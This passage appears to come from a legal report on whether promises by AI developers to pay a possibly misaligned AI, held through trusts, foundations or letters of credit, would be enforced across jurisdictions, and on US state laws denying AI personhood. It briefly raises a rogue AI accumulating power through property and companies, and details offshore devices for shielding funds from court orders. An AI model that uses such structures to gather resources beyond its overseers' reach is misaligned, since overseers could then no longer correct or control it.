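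California has adopted the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act (2005), a model law written for state legislatures. It lets a court refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the judgment or the underlying claim is "repugnant to the public policy of this state or of the United States". The 1962 version mentioned only the claim and the state's own policy, so the trustee could have argued that its claim, for breach of contract, was not repugnant. Under the 2005 version, a judge can also consider the effect of the particular judgment and whether it would offend federal policy. The official commentary still sets a high standard for refusal, requiring that recognition clearly tend to harm public health, public morals or public confidence in the administration of law, or undermine people's security in their individual rights.

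The Act covers only judgments for money. If an English court ordered the developer to preserve the AI's weights or run the model for a thousand hours, the trustee would have to rely on comity to enforce the order in California. American judges have more freedom to refuse to enforce orders of this kind.

A trustee with an English judgment would have more help in continental Europe. The *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), negotiated at the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), requires courts in member countries to enforce one another's civil judgments without retrying the case, and lets them refuse only for listed reasons. Article 7(1)(c) covers judgments that are manifestly incompatible with the enforcing country's public policy, including those that came from unfair proceedings or infringed that country's "security or sovereignty".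 A government that regarded payments to a misaligned AI as a threat to national security could rely on those words.

Article 18 of the convention also allows a country to exclude a specific matter if it has a strong interest in doing so. The European Union has used it to exclude commercial leases of property in its territory. A member country hostile to promises made to AIs could try to exclude them too, and its judges would then not have to decide whether each judgment was offensive. In return, other members would no longer have to enforce that country's judgments on the same subject.

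HCCH lists 33 parties to the convention: the European Union, 26 of its members (all but Denmark), Albania, Andorra, Britain, Montenegro, Ukraine and Uruguay. The United States signed in March 2022 but has not ratified. Britain extended the convention to Gibraltar from April 2026, according to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Britain has not extended it to the Cayman Islands, and Singapore is not a party.

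In Singapore, the trustee could instead use the Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements if the contract chose the High Court exclusively. The Convention also allows a court to refuse a judgment on public-policy grounds only if the conflict with public policy is manifest.

### Arbitral awards

The running example uses arbitration, which both Hague conventions exclude. London awards fall under the New York Convention of 1958, which binds more than 170 countries, including the United States, Britain and Singapore. Article V(2)(b) lets a court refuse an award if enforcing it would be "contrary to the public policy of that country". The convention does not define public policy. The International Bar Association's *Report on the Public Policy Exception in the New York Convention* (2015) covered more than 40 jurisdictions and found that only Australia and the United Arab Emirates had a statute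 defining the term. Elsewhere the courts had developed their own definitions.

| Country | Public policy as a ground for refusing an award, according to the 2015 survey |
|---|---|
| United States | The most basic notions of morality and justice |
| Singapore | The most basic notions of morality and justice |
| England | Illegality, clear injury to the public good, or possibly something wholly offensive to an ordinary, fully informed person |
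| China | Principles of law, society's fundamental interests, national safety, sovereignty and good social customs |
| Kenya | Conflict with the constitution or any other Kenyan law, harm to national interests, or conflict with justice or morality |
| Indonesia | Violation of Indonesian laws and regulations, danger to the national interest, or violation of sovereignty |

If Indonesia or Kenya banned payments to AIs, the ban alone could be enough for a court there to refuse to enforce the award. If the United States or Singapore passed such a ban, a judge there would still have to decide whether it expressed a basic notion of morality and justice. Where the developer keeps its spare assets therefore affects how enforceable the award is, even though the same treaty applies in all four countries.

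The American definition of the public-policy exception comes from *Parsons & Whittemore v. RAKTA* (1974). An American company, Parsons & Whittemore Overseas, was building a paperboard mill in Alexandria for RAKTA, an Egyptian company, when the Six-Day War began in June 1967. Egypt broke off relations with the United States and expelled most Americans, and the US government's aid agency withdrew its support for the project. Parsons & Whittemore abandoned the work, and arbitrators ordered it to pay damages. It argued in court that, as a loyal American company, it had no choice but to leave, so enforcing the award would violate American public policy.

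The federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument and enforced the award. It distinguished the foreign policy of the day from the basic principles that the exception protects. If American officials merely disapproved of bargaining with AIs, or withdrew government contracts from developers that did so, *Parsons* would be a strong precedent for the trustee. It would be less helpful if a statute prohibited such bargains, because no American law had forbidden the company in *Parsons* to finish the mill.

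A later case did involve a legal prohibition. Arbitrators had ordered Cubic Defense Systems, a San Diego contractor, to pay Iran's Ministry of Defence about $2.8 million over a contract made before the 1979 revolution. American sanctions barred Cubic from paying without a government licence. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, still confirmed the award, turning it into an American judgment. The court reasoned that the sanctions restricted payment but did not prevent a court from confirming the award. The US government had also told the court that confirmation would not offend public policy.

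In 2016, the same court allowed Americans who held terrorism judgments against Iran to take the money Cubic owed it. An AI's trustee could likewise win recognition of its award in California, never receive a licence, and then lose the money because Congress gave it to somebody else. The Cubic case also depended on the wording of the sanctions, and Congress could write a ban that prevented confirmation of an award as well as payment.

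Courts sometimes refuse only part of an award. In 1980, a federal court in Georgia enforced a French company's award against the American cable maker Southwire but refused to enforce an extra 5% interest, which it considered a penalty. Wolters Kluwer's *Public Policy*, a summary of research by the arbitration specialist Monique Sasson, lists disproportionate penalties and extremely high interest among the objections that have succeeded. If a developer promised $10 million and agreed to pay triple that on default to make its promise more believable, the additional $20 million could be the hardest part for the trustee to collect.

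Lawyers disagree about how far a court should accept the arbitrators' view of public policy. Some think that if the London tribunal has already rejected the developer's argument that the promise offends public policy, an enforcing court should accept that finding, so that the losing party does not get a second trial. Others think a state cannot leave the protection of its basic principles to private arbitrators. A hostile home state would presumably take the second view.

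### How often courts refuse

The most useful older count for arbitration is in Maurer's *Public Policy Exception Under The New York Convention*, which found around 850 decisions on enforcement in the first 36 volumes of the *Yearbook of Commercial Arbitration*, which run to 2011. Courts refused enforcement in some 70 of them, or about 8%. This figure covers refusals on every ground, including defective notice and arbitrators who exceeded their powers.

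Sasson's research, published in 2022, used court decisions from the publisher Wolters Kluwer's database. Parties raised public policy in 44% of enforcement cases, and 19% of those objections succeeded, so public-policy objections succeeded in about 8% of all enforcement cases. In cases where a party asked a court to set an award aside, public policy was raised in 38% and 21% of those objections succeeded, which is also about 8% of the total.

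The newer figure for public policy alone is therefore about as high as Maurer's for all grounds combined. This may be because the samples differ, not because judges have become more hostile. One reader of Wolters Kluwer's summary complained that the research omitted India, where he said parties raised such challenges almost daily.

There is less evidence on judgments. *Enforcement of foreign judgments, systemic calibration, and the global law market* examined 587 American opinions and found only six in which the court explicitly refused enforcement because the foreign country's court system was inadequate. That ground is separate from public policy and would be very hard to use against an English court, so the study provides little evidence about the trustee's main risk.

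These figures include only cases that reached court and were then recorded in a database. A company that expects to lose will often pay without a fight, which leaves a larger share of doubtful awards in the sample and makes refusal look more common. On the other hand, a claimant whose award plainly breaks local law may never try to enforce it there, which makes refusal look rarer. As with the figures for forum clauses, most of the disputes were ordinary commercial ones, so 8% would probably understate the risk of refusal after a ban.

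### The SPEECH Act as a model for a hostile statute

A legislature can limit the enforcement of a class of foreign judgments itself rather than leave the matter to judges, as Congress did for foreign defamation judgments in the SPEECH Act of 2010. English libel law was then much more favourable to claimants than American law, and foreign claimants sometimes sued American writers in London. For example, the Saudi businessman Khalid bin Mahfouz won a judgment against the New York author Rachel Ehrenfeld over a book that had sold 23 copies in England.

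American courts had already refused some English libel judgments under the ordinary public-policy exception, including a New York trial court in 1992 and Maryland's highest court in 1997. But a writer could not be sure of the outcome in advance, and Ehrenfeld failed to get a ruling at home because New York's courts lacked jurisdiction over bin Mahfouz. The SPEECH Act changed the position in several ways:

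- American courts must refuse a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law would have in that case, or the defendant would have lost in an American court anyway.
- The person who holds the judgment has to prove this.
- That person must also show that the foreign court had jurisdiction by American constitutional standards.
- An American defendant can sue first for a declaration that the judgment is unenforceable.
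- A defendant who successfully resists enforcement can normally recover reasonable legal fees.

In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), a federal appeals court applied the Act and refused to enforce a Nova Scotia judgment of about C$427,000. The owners of a Canadian lodge had won it against a Mississippi blogger who did not defend the case. The court refused because Canadian law gave speech less protection and the owners had not shown that they would have won in Mississippi.

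A similar statute on AIs might bar American courts from enforcing any foreign judgment or award for an AI's benefit unless American law would have enforced the same promise. English law and London arbitration would then lose most of their value in the United States, since the trustee could collect there only what it could have won without them. Before the trustee tried to collect, the developer could also seek a declaration that the judgment or award was unenforceable, and it might recover its legal fees.

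California could pass such a statute for judgments, because state law governs their recognition. It would have much less power over awards, which the Federal Arbitration Act and the New York Convention protect. Congress could legislate for both judgments and awards. The SPEECH Act applies to decisions of courts and other tribunals "of a foreign country", a phrase that probably excludes private arbitrators, so the new statute would have to mention awards expressly. If it conflicted with the Convention, American courts would follow the later statute, even though the United States would then breach the treaty.

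Congress might avoid that breach by declaring that disputes over promises to AIs cannot be arbitrated. Article V(2)(a) of the convention allows a court to refuse an award on a subject that its own law does not allow arbitrators to decide. Congress already restricted arbitration for one class of disputes in 2022, when it let people who allege sexual harassment or assault reject arbitration agreements they made before the dispute arose.

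A statute modeled on the SPEECH Act would do no more than deny recognition to a foreign judgment. Congress considered but did not enact a harsher approach to libel in the Free Speech Protection Act, which would have let American writers sue the foreign claimant for damages. A comparable provision for AIs could let the developer recover whatever the trustee had collected abroad from the trustee's American property.

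Drafting the statute would be harder than it was for libel, because a court can easily tell whether a judgment is for defamation. An award to a Cayman purpose trust might state that the money is for an AI, but under Nardo's proposal the award would go to a human proxy, whose promise to the AI is separate from the contract. To cover awards like this, Congress would have to let judges consider what the proxy intended to do with the money, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

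## Would a promise to an AI offend a home state's public policy?

No American state appears to have banned payments for an AI's benefit. The closest laws are a few recent state statutes that deny AIs legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties as people and companies do. Anyone asking an American court to reject the trustee's claim would cite these statutes as evidence of public policy, so their wording matters.

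### Four laws and a wave of bills

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills to ban AI personhood since 2022, and four where such bills have become law. Idaho was the first, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) quotes Idaho's rule that AI, along with animals, objects and parts of the natural environment, "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho".

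North Dakota followed in 2023, but Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition before they passed the bill. The enacted law only gives a general definition of "person" for reading the state's other statutes, though AI Frontiers treats it as another ban. Tennessee's law, which dates from April 2026, also defines "person." According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the term in the Tennessee Code no longer includes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

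Utah's law is stricter. Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity, which includes a court, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence or any of ten other categories, including bodies of water and weather. "Legal personhood" covers the rights and obligations of other legal persons as well as those of individuals, so a Utah judge could not avoid the ban by treating an AI as a kind of company.

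Several other states have considered similar laws. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* describes bills in South Carolina and Washington that copy Utah's definitions and its list of eleven categories. The Missouri House's *HB 721* had the same design. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for a bill denying AI personhood. The bill then stalled in the state Senate, but its sponsor, Cody Maynard, expects to bring back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill under which AI could not be a person or a shield from criminal liability.

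Under Ohio's bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, the law would not treat an AI as "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title" to property of any kind, expressly including financial accounts and digital assets. In the legislature's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, Strohacker (2025) interprets this as a ban on AIs owning property. The bill's next clause would attribute any assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last in November 2025. According to Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, a Missouri senator's bill would also stop AIs from holding title to property. A committee heard it in March 2026, but it was not among the four laws in force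 that September.

| Main effect | Laws in force | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Denies AI the status of a person | Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee | Oklahoma, Kentucky |
| Forbids courts and officials to grant or recognise that status | Utah | South Carolina, Washington, Missouri (2025) |
| Forbids AI to hold property | None | Ohio, Missouri (2026) |

### Why a ban on recognition matters for foreign arrangements

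If another country let AIs own property and sue in their own names, an AI that brought a claim in an American court would already have legal status under that country's law. American courts accept foreign companies as legal persons on this basis, although no American law created them.

In Idaho, the AI's lawyer could argue that a judge who accepts a foreign status is not granting one. The statute does not rule out this argument, but the argument might well fail because the words "in the state of Idaho" could also cover acceptance. Utah's statute rules it out by forbidding recognition as well as granting, and it applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase presumably also overrides the ordinary rules on respect for foreign companies.

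A Utah judge could hear a claim by the trustee of the Cayman trust in the running example without treating the AI as a person, because the trustee is a human or a company. Utah's ban would become relevant if the trust deed gave the AI legal powers of its own, such as a power to dismiss the trustee, because a judge who upheld the dismissal would be treating the AI as the holder of a right. The founders could avoid this by giving the power to a human protector, though the AI would then have to trust one more person. A foreign company that an AI runs without human members would be a harder case, because the four laws don't address who may run a company.

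### Do these laws condemn a payment made through a human?

A judge could read bans on AI personhood, such as Idaho's, as showing that legislators don't want AIs to have wealth, even indirectly. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, told the law professor Sital Kalantry that personhood could give machines "the same standing as humans or corporations in courts and contracts" (Kalantry 2025, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*). A contract that a human trustee enforces on an AI's behalf comes fairly close to what Nichols wanted to prevent, and a ban that anyone could escape by hiring a trustee would achieve little.

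There is also a safety argument. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, object to giving AIs personhood "either directly or by proxy" because they think almost any rights for AIs would gradually disempower humans. AI Frontiers opposes the bills but accepts that a rogue AI might use property, contracts and companies to accumulate power. This concern is stronger when the AI receiving the promise is one its own developer believes to be misaligned.

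Pet trusts are the best reply. Idaho and Utah list animals alongside AI among the things that cannot be legal persons, yet both states, like every other American state, have a statute that lets people leave money in trust for a pet's care. Under California's Probate Code, caring for an animal is a lawful noncharitable purpose for a trust. Legislators can therefore deny a being every legal right and still let a human take on a duty to spend money on it.

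The analogy to pet trusts has limits. Legislatures passed the pet statutes because the older law of trusts often left nobody able to enforce a gift for a pet's care, and they have passed no equivalent for AIs. An AI that gave binding instructions would also be much closer to an owner than a dog is, since a dog can't bargain for the money or tell the trustee what to buy.

The sponsors' stated aims also help the trustee. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard said he wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto an AI, and he compared AI to a hammer, which has no rights. The developer in the example remains just as liable for harm after it promises the money. And if an AI is only a tool, a promise to pay for its computing is hard to distinguish from a promise to maintain a machine. Maynard's concern about liability would count against the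 trustee only if the developer moved so much money into trusts that it could no longer pay the people its AI had injured.

Some of the laws are also weak evidence that a state has a considered view about AI. Idaho's predates ChatGPT, and Liebman reports that Nichols warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots. Washington's bill followed a vote in Everett to give a river legal rights. The bills in Ohio and Missouri that mention property are better evidence, but they have not passed.

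Existing laws probably do not establish a public policy against the promise, as long as a human trustee decides how to spend the money. Cardozo's test requires more than the absence of a right, and a judge can infer very little from a definition of "person" about what a company may do with its own funds. The case for refusal becomes stronger as the AI gains control over the spending.

### The running example under each type of law

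If California copied Tennessee's definition, the $10 million promise would probably survive, because the developer and the trustee would both still be persons and the contract would not require the AI to be one. The drafters should avoid naming the AI as a party or as a beneficiary with rights.

Under a law copied from Utah's, the result should be the same as long as no judge has to give legal effect to the AI's own acts. The arbitrators would have to decide whether the AI cooperated, and the trustee might want to know what the AI prefers. Both are questions of fact, which a court can consider without recognising the AI as a person, just as it can consider whether a dog is healthy.

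Ohio's bill would cause more trouble. If the trustee had to follow the AI's instructions, a judge might conclude that the AI was "controlling" the money. The attribution clause is a bigger problem, because money held in trust for an AI is arguably "associated with" the AI. If so, the law would attribute the $10 million to the developer that had just paid it, and the developer's creditors might ask a court to let them take the money.

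A narrower reading is more plausible. The clause seems to be meant for assets that would otherwise have no legal owner, and the trustee is already the legal owner of the trust's money. A literal reading would also cause confusion in ordinary business, because it would be unclear whether a customer's work with an AI belonged to the developer, the customer or both. But a hostile judge would have some statutory text to rely on, which the Idaho and Tennessee laws do not provide.

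An Ohio court could not move money in a Singapore bank merely by deciding that it belonged to the developer. The court would need power over someone who could move the money. The essay *Ohio House Bill 469* raises a similar problem within the United States, which is how Ohio would get Michigan to enforce Ohio's claim to Michigan land owned by an AI.

Suppose California passed a statute that read, "No person may transfer money or property for the benefit of an AI system." A judge would no longer have to infer a policy from laws about personhood, and the choice of English law would almost certainly fail in California's courts.

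There could still be a dispute about what the ban covered. Read literally, it might stop a developer from paying its own model's electricity bill, yet allow a donation to malaria prevention that an AI had chosen, because the benefit goes to people. A careful legislature would therefore ban payments made in return for an AI's cooperation or at its direction. That wording would also cover the charitable donation, even one as small as the $4,000 that Greenblatt and Fish gave away, and would leave a trustee little basis for arguing that the donation was exempt.

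### Whose policy counts when states disagree?

California, where the developer is based, is not one of the four states with a law against AI personhood. Kalantry describes a California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The trustee's claim is consistent with that law, which keeps humans responsible for what AIs do. A California judge would currently have no obvious statute on which to base a refusal.

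If the home state has no relevant policy, another state's law would not usually supply one. Under section 187, the policy that matters in the example is California's, so Utah's statute would not count merely because the developer has customers in Utah.

Utah's public policy could matter if the trustee won a judgment in London and took it to Utah to seize a data centre there. The trustee might do better to have the judgment recognised in California first, because American states must enforce one another's money judgments even when they disapprove of the underlying claim. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the US Supreme Court made Mississippi honour a Missouri judgment based on a gambling contract that was a crime in Mississippi. But courts disagree about whether this duty extends to a judgment that only recognises a foreign one.

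The example uses arbitration, however, and the New York Convention refers to the public policy of the country. Laws in four of the fifty states are weak evidence of a national policy, particularly when two of them only define a word and Congress appears to have passed nothing on the subject.

Federal policy on AI has mostly been directed at the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI that set up a task force to challenge state laws. According to HPPR, the White House had given no sign by June 2026 of suing a state or withholding money under the order. SAN notes that the order does not deal with personhood. The trustee might cite it to show that federal officials want fewer restrictions on AI companies, but that would not show that they approve of payments to the companies' models. The order also gives the developer no basis for claiming that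 federal policy forbids such payments.

Official statements in Europe also concern legal status rather than payment. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most autonomous robots might eventually need a legal status of their own, but said in 2020 that AI systems have no legal personality. Neither resolution is binding. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an AI cannot be an inventor under British patent law because an inventor must be a natural person. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility of legal personality for some AIs in a 2025 discussion paper. None of this would prevent an English company from promising money to a human trustee. China does not appear to have taken an official position.

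### A legal challenge and the charge of prematurity

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, is challenging Utah's law in state court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the statute is vague and unconstitutional on its face, partly on separation-of-powers grounds. The Regulatory Review described the case as pending in June 2026. A victory would leave Utah's judges free to decide whether to recognise an AI as a person. They could still refuse, and the decision would not directly affect a trustee who never asked for that recognition.

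Critics also think legislators are acting too early. AI Frontiers argues that some form of legal status may prove useful for holding advanced AIs accountable, and that broad bans will be hard to reverse. It prefers narrower rules, such as a ban on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts. Narrower rules are not necessarily better for the trustee, because a ban on bank accounts could affect the promise more directly than a general denial of personhood does.

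The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and suggests that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. A judge has to apply the statute as it stands, so this criticism would not defeat a clear ban. It could still help the trustee if a court has to decide whether a policy is fundamental, since a policy this recent and disputed is hard to call a deep-rooted tradition. But a payment might not fall due for a decade or more, and if nobody has repealed these laws by then, a judge may find it much easier to treat them as settled policy.

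## In what legal form, and where, could assets be held for an AI?

The AI in the running example cannot own the $10 million, so a person or an organisation has to hold it. The legal form of the arrangement determines who owns the money, who can sue if the holder misuses it, and who can change the terms.

The running example uses a purpose trust, in which the trustee owns the money. A foundation could instead own the money itself, since it is a legal person like a company, though it usually has no shareholders and exists to carry out its founder's aims. An ordinary company could also own the money and leave its decisions to software, perhaps to the AI itself. An agent or bank could be responsible for only the payment, through escrow or a standby letter of credit, which is a bank's own promise to pay a named person who presents certain documents.

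| Form | Who owns the assets | Who can enforce the holder's duties | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose trust | The trustee, as a fund separate from its own property | The enforcer | Anyone to whom the deed gives that power, or a court |
| Foundation | The foundation | Its supervisor or others named in its constitution | The founder, board or supervisor, depending on the constitution |
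| Software-run company | The company | Possibly nobody outside the company | The software and any human owners |
| Escrow | Often the developer, until release | The parties to the agreement | The same parties, acting together |
| Standby letter of credit | Nobody holds a fund; the bank owes a debt | The named payee | The bank, with the payee's consent |

### An enforcer in place of a beneficiary

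Courts that follow English law traditionally refuse to uphold a private trust for a purpose, because it has no beneficiary who can enforce it. Charitable trusts are the main exception, since a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue to enforce them. Several offshore jurisdictions have solved the problem by letting the founder appoint an enforcer, a person who can take the trustee to court without being a beneficiary.

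The Cayman Islands introduced STAR trusts in 1997 through the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law, which is now part of its Trusts Act. A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, provided the purposes are lawful and not contrary to public policy. Only an enforcer can sue the trustee. A human beneficiary cannot sue unless the deed or a court also makes that person an enforcer, so an AI supported by the trust would be no worse off in this respect than a human beneficiary.

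STAR trusts have no time limit. If a trust's purpose becomes impossible, unlawful or obsolete, the trustee has to ask the court to change it in keeping with the trust's general intent. This could easily happen to a trust for a particular model, because the developer might delete the model. The deed should therefore record the AI's second and third choices, so that a judge does not have to guess what the AI would have wanted.

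The Cook Islands, a self-governing country in the South Pacific, had an earlier version of the same idea. Its *International Trusts Act 1984* let a foreigner set up a trust for any purpose and name someone to enforce it, but the property had to go to human beings within a hundred years. The *International Trusts Amendment Act 1995-96* removed that condition and the limit on a trust's duration.

The 1996 amendment also removed the settlor's automatic right to enforce a purpose trust, so a home court has one fewer power it could order the developer to use. The AI could not sue an enforcer who lost interest. If the enforcer leaves and the deed provides no successor, the trustees must ask the court to appoint one, and the Cook Islands attorney general can enforce the trust in the meantime. An AI would have little reason to rely on a foreign official who had never heard of it, so the deed should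 name several successors.

American law is more restrictive. At least thirty states had adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute, by 2016 (Galligan, 2016, *The Hague Convention on Trusts and the Uniform Trust Code*). The code allows purpose trusts and lets the deed or a court appoint someone to enforce them, but nobody can enforce them for more than 21 years. If a court finds that a trust has more money than its purpose needs, the surplus goes back to the settlor unless the deed provides otherwise. A judge who thought $10 million was far too much to spend on one model's computing could return most of it to the developer. California has not adopted the code, but its Probate Code also has a 21-year limit.

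Twenty-one years may be enough for an AI that wants the money spent as soon as people have verified its cooperation. The limit is an obstacle if the money has to be held until the world is stable, as in Redwood's proposal, and then support something lasting. If the AI's wishes are charitable, an ordinary charitable trust avoids the limit, but the home state's attorney general would supervise the trust.

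### Foundations, escrow and letters of credit

Redwood's proposal uses a foundation, a term that means different things in different countries. An American foundation is usually a nonprofit corporation or a charitable trust. Cayman's foundation company, introduced in 2017, can operate without shareholders if it has a supervisor, who does roughly the job of an enforcer. The company is a legal person, so it can sign the contract with the developer, sue for the money, rent computers and employ people to check the AI's work. It can also replace its directors without transferring property, whereas a trust's assets have to be transferred to each new trustee. The constitution is the main thing to check, because it may let the founder change the foundation's aims or close it.

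Escrow is simpler and suits a short wait. The developer, a human proxy and an escrow agent might agree that the agent will release the $10 million when three named researchers certify that the AI has disclosed a real security hole. But the parties to a contract can usually change it, so the developer and the proxy could agree to send the money back without the AI's consent.

Under an escrow agreement, the developer may still own the money until it is released, so the developer's creditors could claim it. If ownership passes to the agent instead, the risk is that the agent's creditors could claim it. HCCH's *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026) warns that a contract alone typically cannot protect property if the person who received it becomes insolvent. One remedy is for the agent to hold the money as a trustee.

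A standby letter of credit would give the trustee a claim against a bank. The developer would ask a bank, perhaps in Singapore, to promise to pay the trustee $10 million on receiving the researchers' certificate. If the certificate is in order, the bank must pay even if the developer insists that the AI cheated, with fraud as the main exception. The bank then recovers the money from the developer. Neither the bank nor the developer can cancel an irrevocable letter without the trustee's consent.

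A standby letter of credit protects well against a developer that changes its mind, because the bank only has to check a certificate and does not have to judge the AI's conduct. Payment therefore depends on the people who sign the certificate. Letters of credit also expire. Standby letters commonly run for a year and renew automatically unless the bank gives notice, and under the American Uniform Commercial Code even one described as perpetual ends after five years. The trustee should insist on a right to claim the full amount if the bank declines to renew, and could then hold the money in the purpose trust for as long as necessary.

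### Protective clauses in Cook Islands law

Many offshore jurisdictions have laws that protect trusts from foreign courts, and the Cook Islands has some of the strongest. Its parliament added most of these protections through the *International Trusts Amendment Act 1989* and strengthened them in 1996. The *International Trusts Amendment Act 1999* changed the sections on fraud, court proceedings and protectors again, so a drafter would need the current version, although the earlier texts show how the system was designed.

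Under the Cook Islands' firewall rule, local law alone determines whether a trust is valid, what it means and what its trustees may do. A court may not set the trust aside because it conflicts with foreign law or defeats a right someone holds under foreign law. If the United States banned payments to AIs after the $10 million had reached a Cook Islands trust, the ban would not give a judge there grounds to undo the transfer.

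The firewall has a gap for corporate settlors, because it leaves room for the law of a company's place of incorporation to determine what the company has the capacity to do. The company's home state could therefore declare that AI developers have no capacity to fund trusts for AIs, and ask the Cook Islands court to treat later transfers as invalid. The trustee could answer that another section forbids courts to question a settlor's capacity merely because foreign law is inconsistent with the Act. It is unclear which argument would win.

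The Act also bars Cook Islands courts from recognising a foreign judgment against a settlor, trustee, protector or beneficiary, to the extent that the judgment rests on law inconsistent with the Act or concerns a matter that Cook Islands law governs. The bar applies despite any treaty. The 1989 definition of a judgment includes orders of criminal courts, so the developer's home state could not avoid the bar simply by prosecuting the developer and obtaining a forfeiture order.

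But the rule also blocks judgments that would help the AI. Suppose a trustee with an office in London spent the money on itself, and the enforcer sued there and won. A Cook Islands court would probably have to ignore the English judgment, because the trustee's duties are a matter of Cook Islands law. The enforcer would have to sue again in the Cook Islands.

Creditors of the developer might claim that it funded the trust to cheat them. Under the 1989 and 1996 texts, the creditor must prove beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal cases, that the settlor's main aim was to defraud that particular creditor and that the transfer left too little property to pay the claim. Several rules then limit the claim further:

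- If the settlor's remaining property was worth more than the claim, the court must treat the transfer as honest.
- A transfer made before the creditor's claim arose is safe.
- A transfer made more than two years after the claim arose is safe if the creditor fails to sue within a year of it, although these time limits do not help a settlor whom the creditor was already suing.
- The court may not even freeze the assets temporarily unless the creditor first meets the criminal standard of proof on several points.
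- A creditor who wins can take only the property that would otherwise have paid the claim, and the trust keeps the rest.

The 1989 text joins the two-year and one-year tests with "and". Alper Law's *Limitation Periods and Burden of Proof in Cook Islands Trust Law* treats the two-year gap as enough on its own, which is even more favourable to the settlor.

An AI's trust would seldom need these rules. A developer worth billions would still be solvent after giving away $10 million. If a ban came later, any claim based on the ban would arise after the transfer and fail for that reason alone. The time limits matter more to people who had been injured by the developer's products before the transfer but had not yet sued.

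A duress clause in a trust deed requires the trustee to ignore instructions that a settlor or protector gives under a court's compulsion, and it may remove that person from office automatically. Grammatikova and Konstantinidou, in *A Four‑Lock Fortress*, report that the High Court of the Cook Islands upheld such clauses in a dispute between the US Federal Trade Commission and the Andersons, an American couple. They treat the case as proof that foreign orders cannot reach a trustee bound only by Cook Islands law. That may be true of the trustee, but an American court jailed the Andersons for contempt when the money did not come back. A developer's directors would have to consider that risk before signing such a deed.

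Under the 1996 amendment, the deed can also provide for the trust's governing law to change as soon as somebody determines that a specified event has happened. A trust from another country can register in the Cook Islands if it has a suitable trustee there, so the Cayman deed in the running example could provide for the trust to move there if, for example, a bill against AI trusts is introduced in Cayman's parliament.

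Changing the governing law would not move the $10 million out of Singapore. The trustee or its replacement would still have to instruct the bank to transfer the money while the bank was free to comply. The trigger therefore has to come early, so the trust will sometimes move because of a bill that never passes. Whoever decides that the trigger has occurred also becomes an obvious target for pressure.

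### A law written for debtors

Cook Islands law suits people who want to keep their money away from creditors and perhaps get it back later. Under section 13C of the Act, a trust remains valid even if the settlor keeps the power to revoke it, change its terms, and direct or dismiss the trustee, and even if the settlor is the sole beneficiary. An AI would have good reason to distrust a developer that kept any of these powers, because the developer could use them to cancel the promise, or a home court could order it to. Grammatikova and Konstantinidou argue that the trust is strong because no single person controls it, but the statute does not guarantee this, so the developer has to give up control in the deed.

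The 1984 Act made it an offence, with some exceptions, to disclose a trust's affairs. That secrecy may help a debtor, but it also suits an AI poorly, because the AI needs evidence that the trust exists, that it holds the money and that the trustee has kept earlier promises. The drafters should make sure the trustee can lawfully publish its accounts.

Under the 1996 text, registration lasts at most five years. If the trustee misses the renewal deadline, the registrar can remove the trust from the register. The Act then stops protecting the trust, which can never be registered again. A trust intended to last fifty years would need about ten renewals, and the AI might be unable to remind anyone when they are due.

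### When other countries have to recognise the trust

A firewall binds only the courts of the country that enacted it. If the trustee has money or a dispute elsewhere, the courts there decide whether to treat the arrangement as a trust. Some of them decide this under the *Convention on the Law applicable to Trusts and on their Recognition* (1985), usually called the Hague Trusts Convention. Under it, a court that recognises a trust must at least treat the trust's property as a separate fund and let the trustee sue on the trust's behalf.

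In 2016, Galligan listed the parties to the Hague Trusts Convention as Australia, Britain, parts of Canada, Hong Kong, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Malta, Monaco, the Netherlands, San Marino and Switzerland. Cyprus and Panama have joined since. The United States signed in 1988 but has not ratified, and neither Singapore nor the Cook Islands is a party. Britain's ratification covered territories including Bermuda, Jersey and the British Virgin Islands, but the list Britain published in 1993 did not include Cayman. A Cayman trust can still qualify for recognition unless the country where recognition is sought has used Article 21 to limit it to trusts governed by the law of a party.

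| Article | Rule | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A trustee must control a separate fund for a beneficiary or a specified purpose | The Cayman purpose trust qualifies |
| 6 | The settlor's chosen law governs if it provides for that kind of trust | Cayman law does |
| 13 | A country need not recognise a trust whose main connections are with countries that lack that kind of trust | Open to argument, because the developer and the AI are in the United States and the money is in Singapore |
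| 15 | Courts can still apply rules that people cannot waive, such as protection for creditors in insolvency | The developer's creditors could rely on this |
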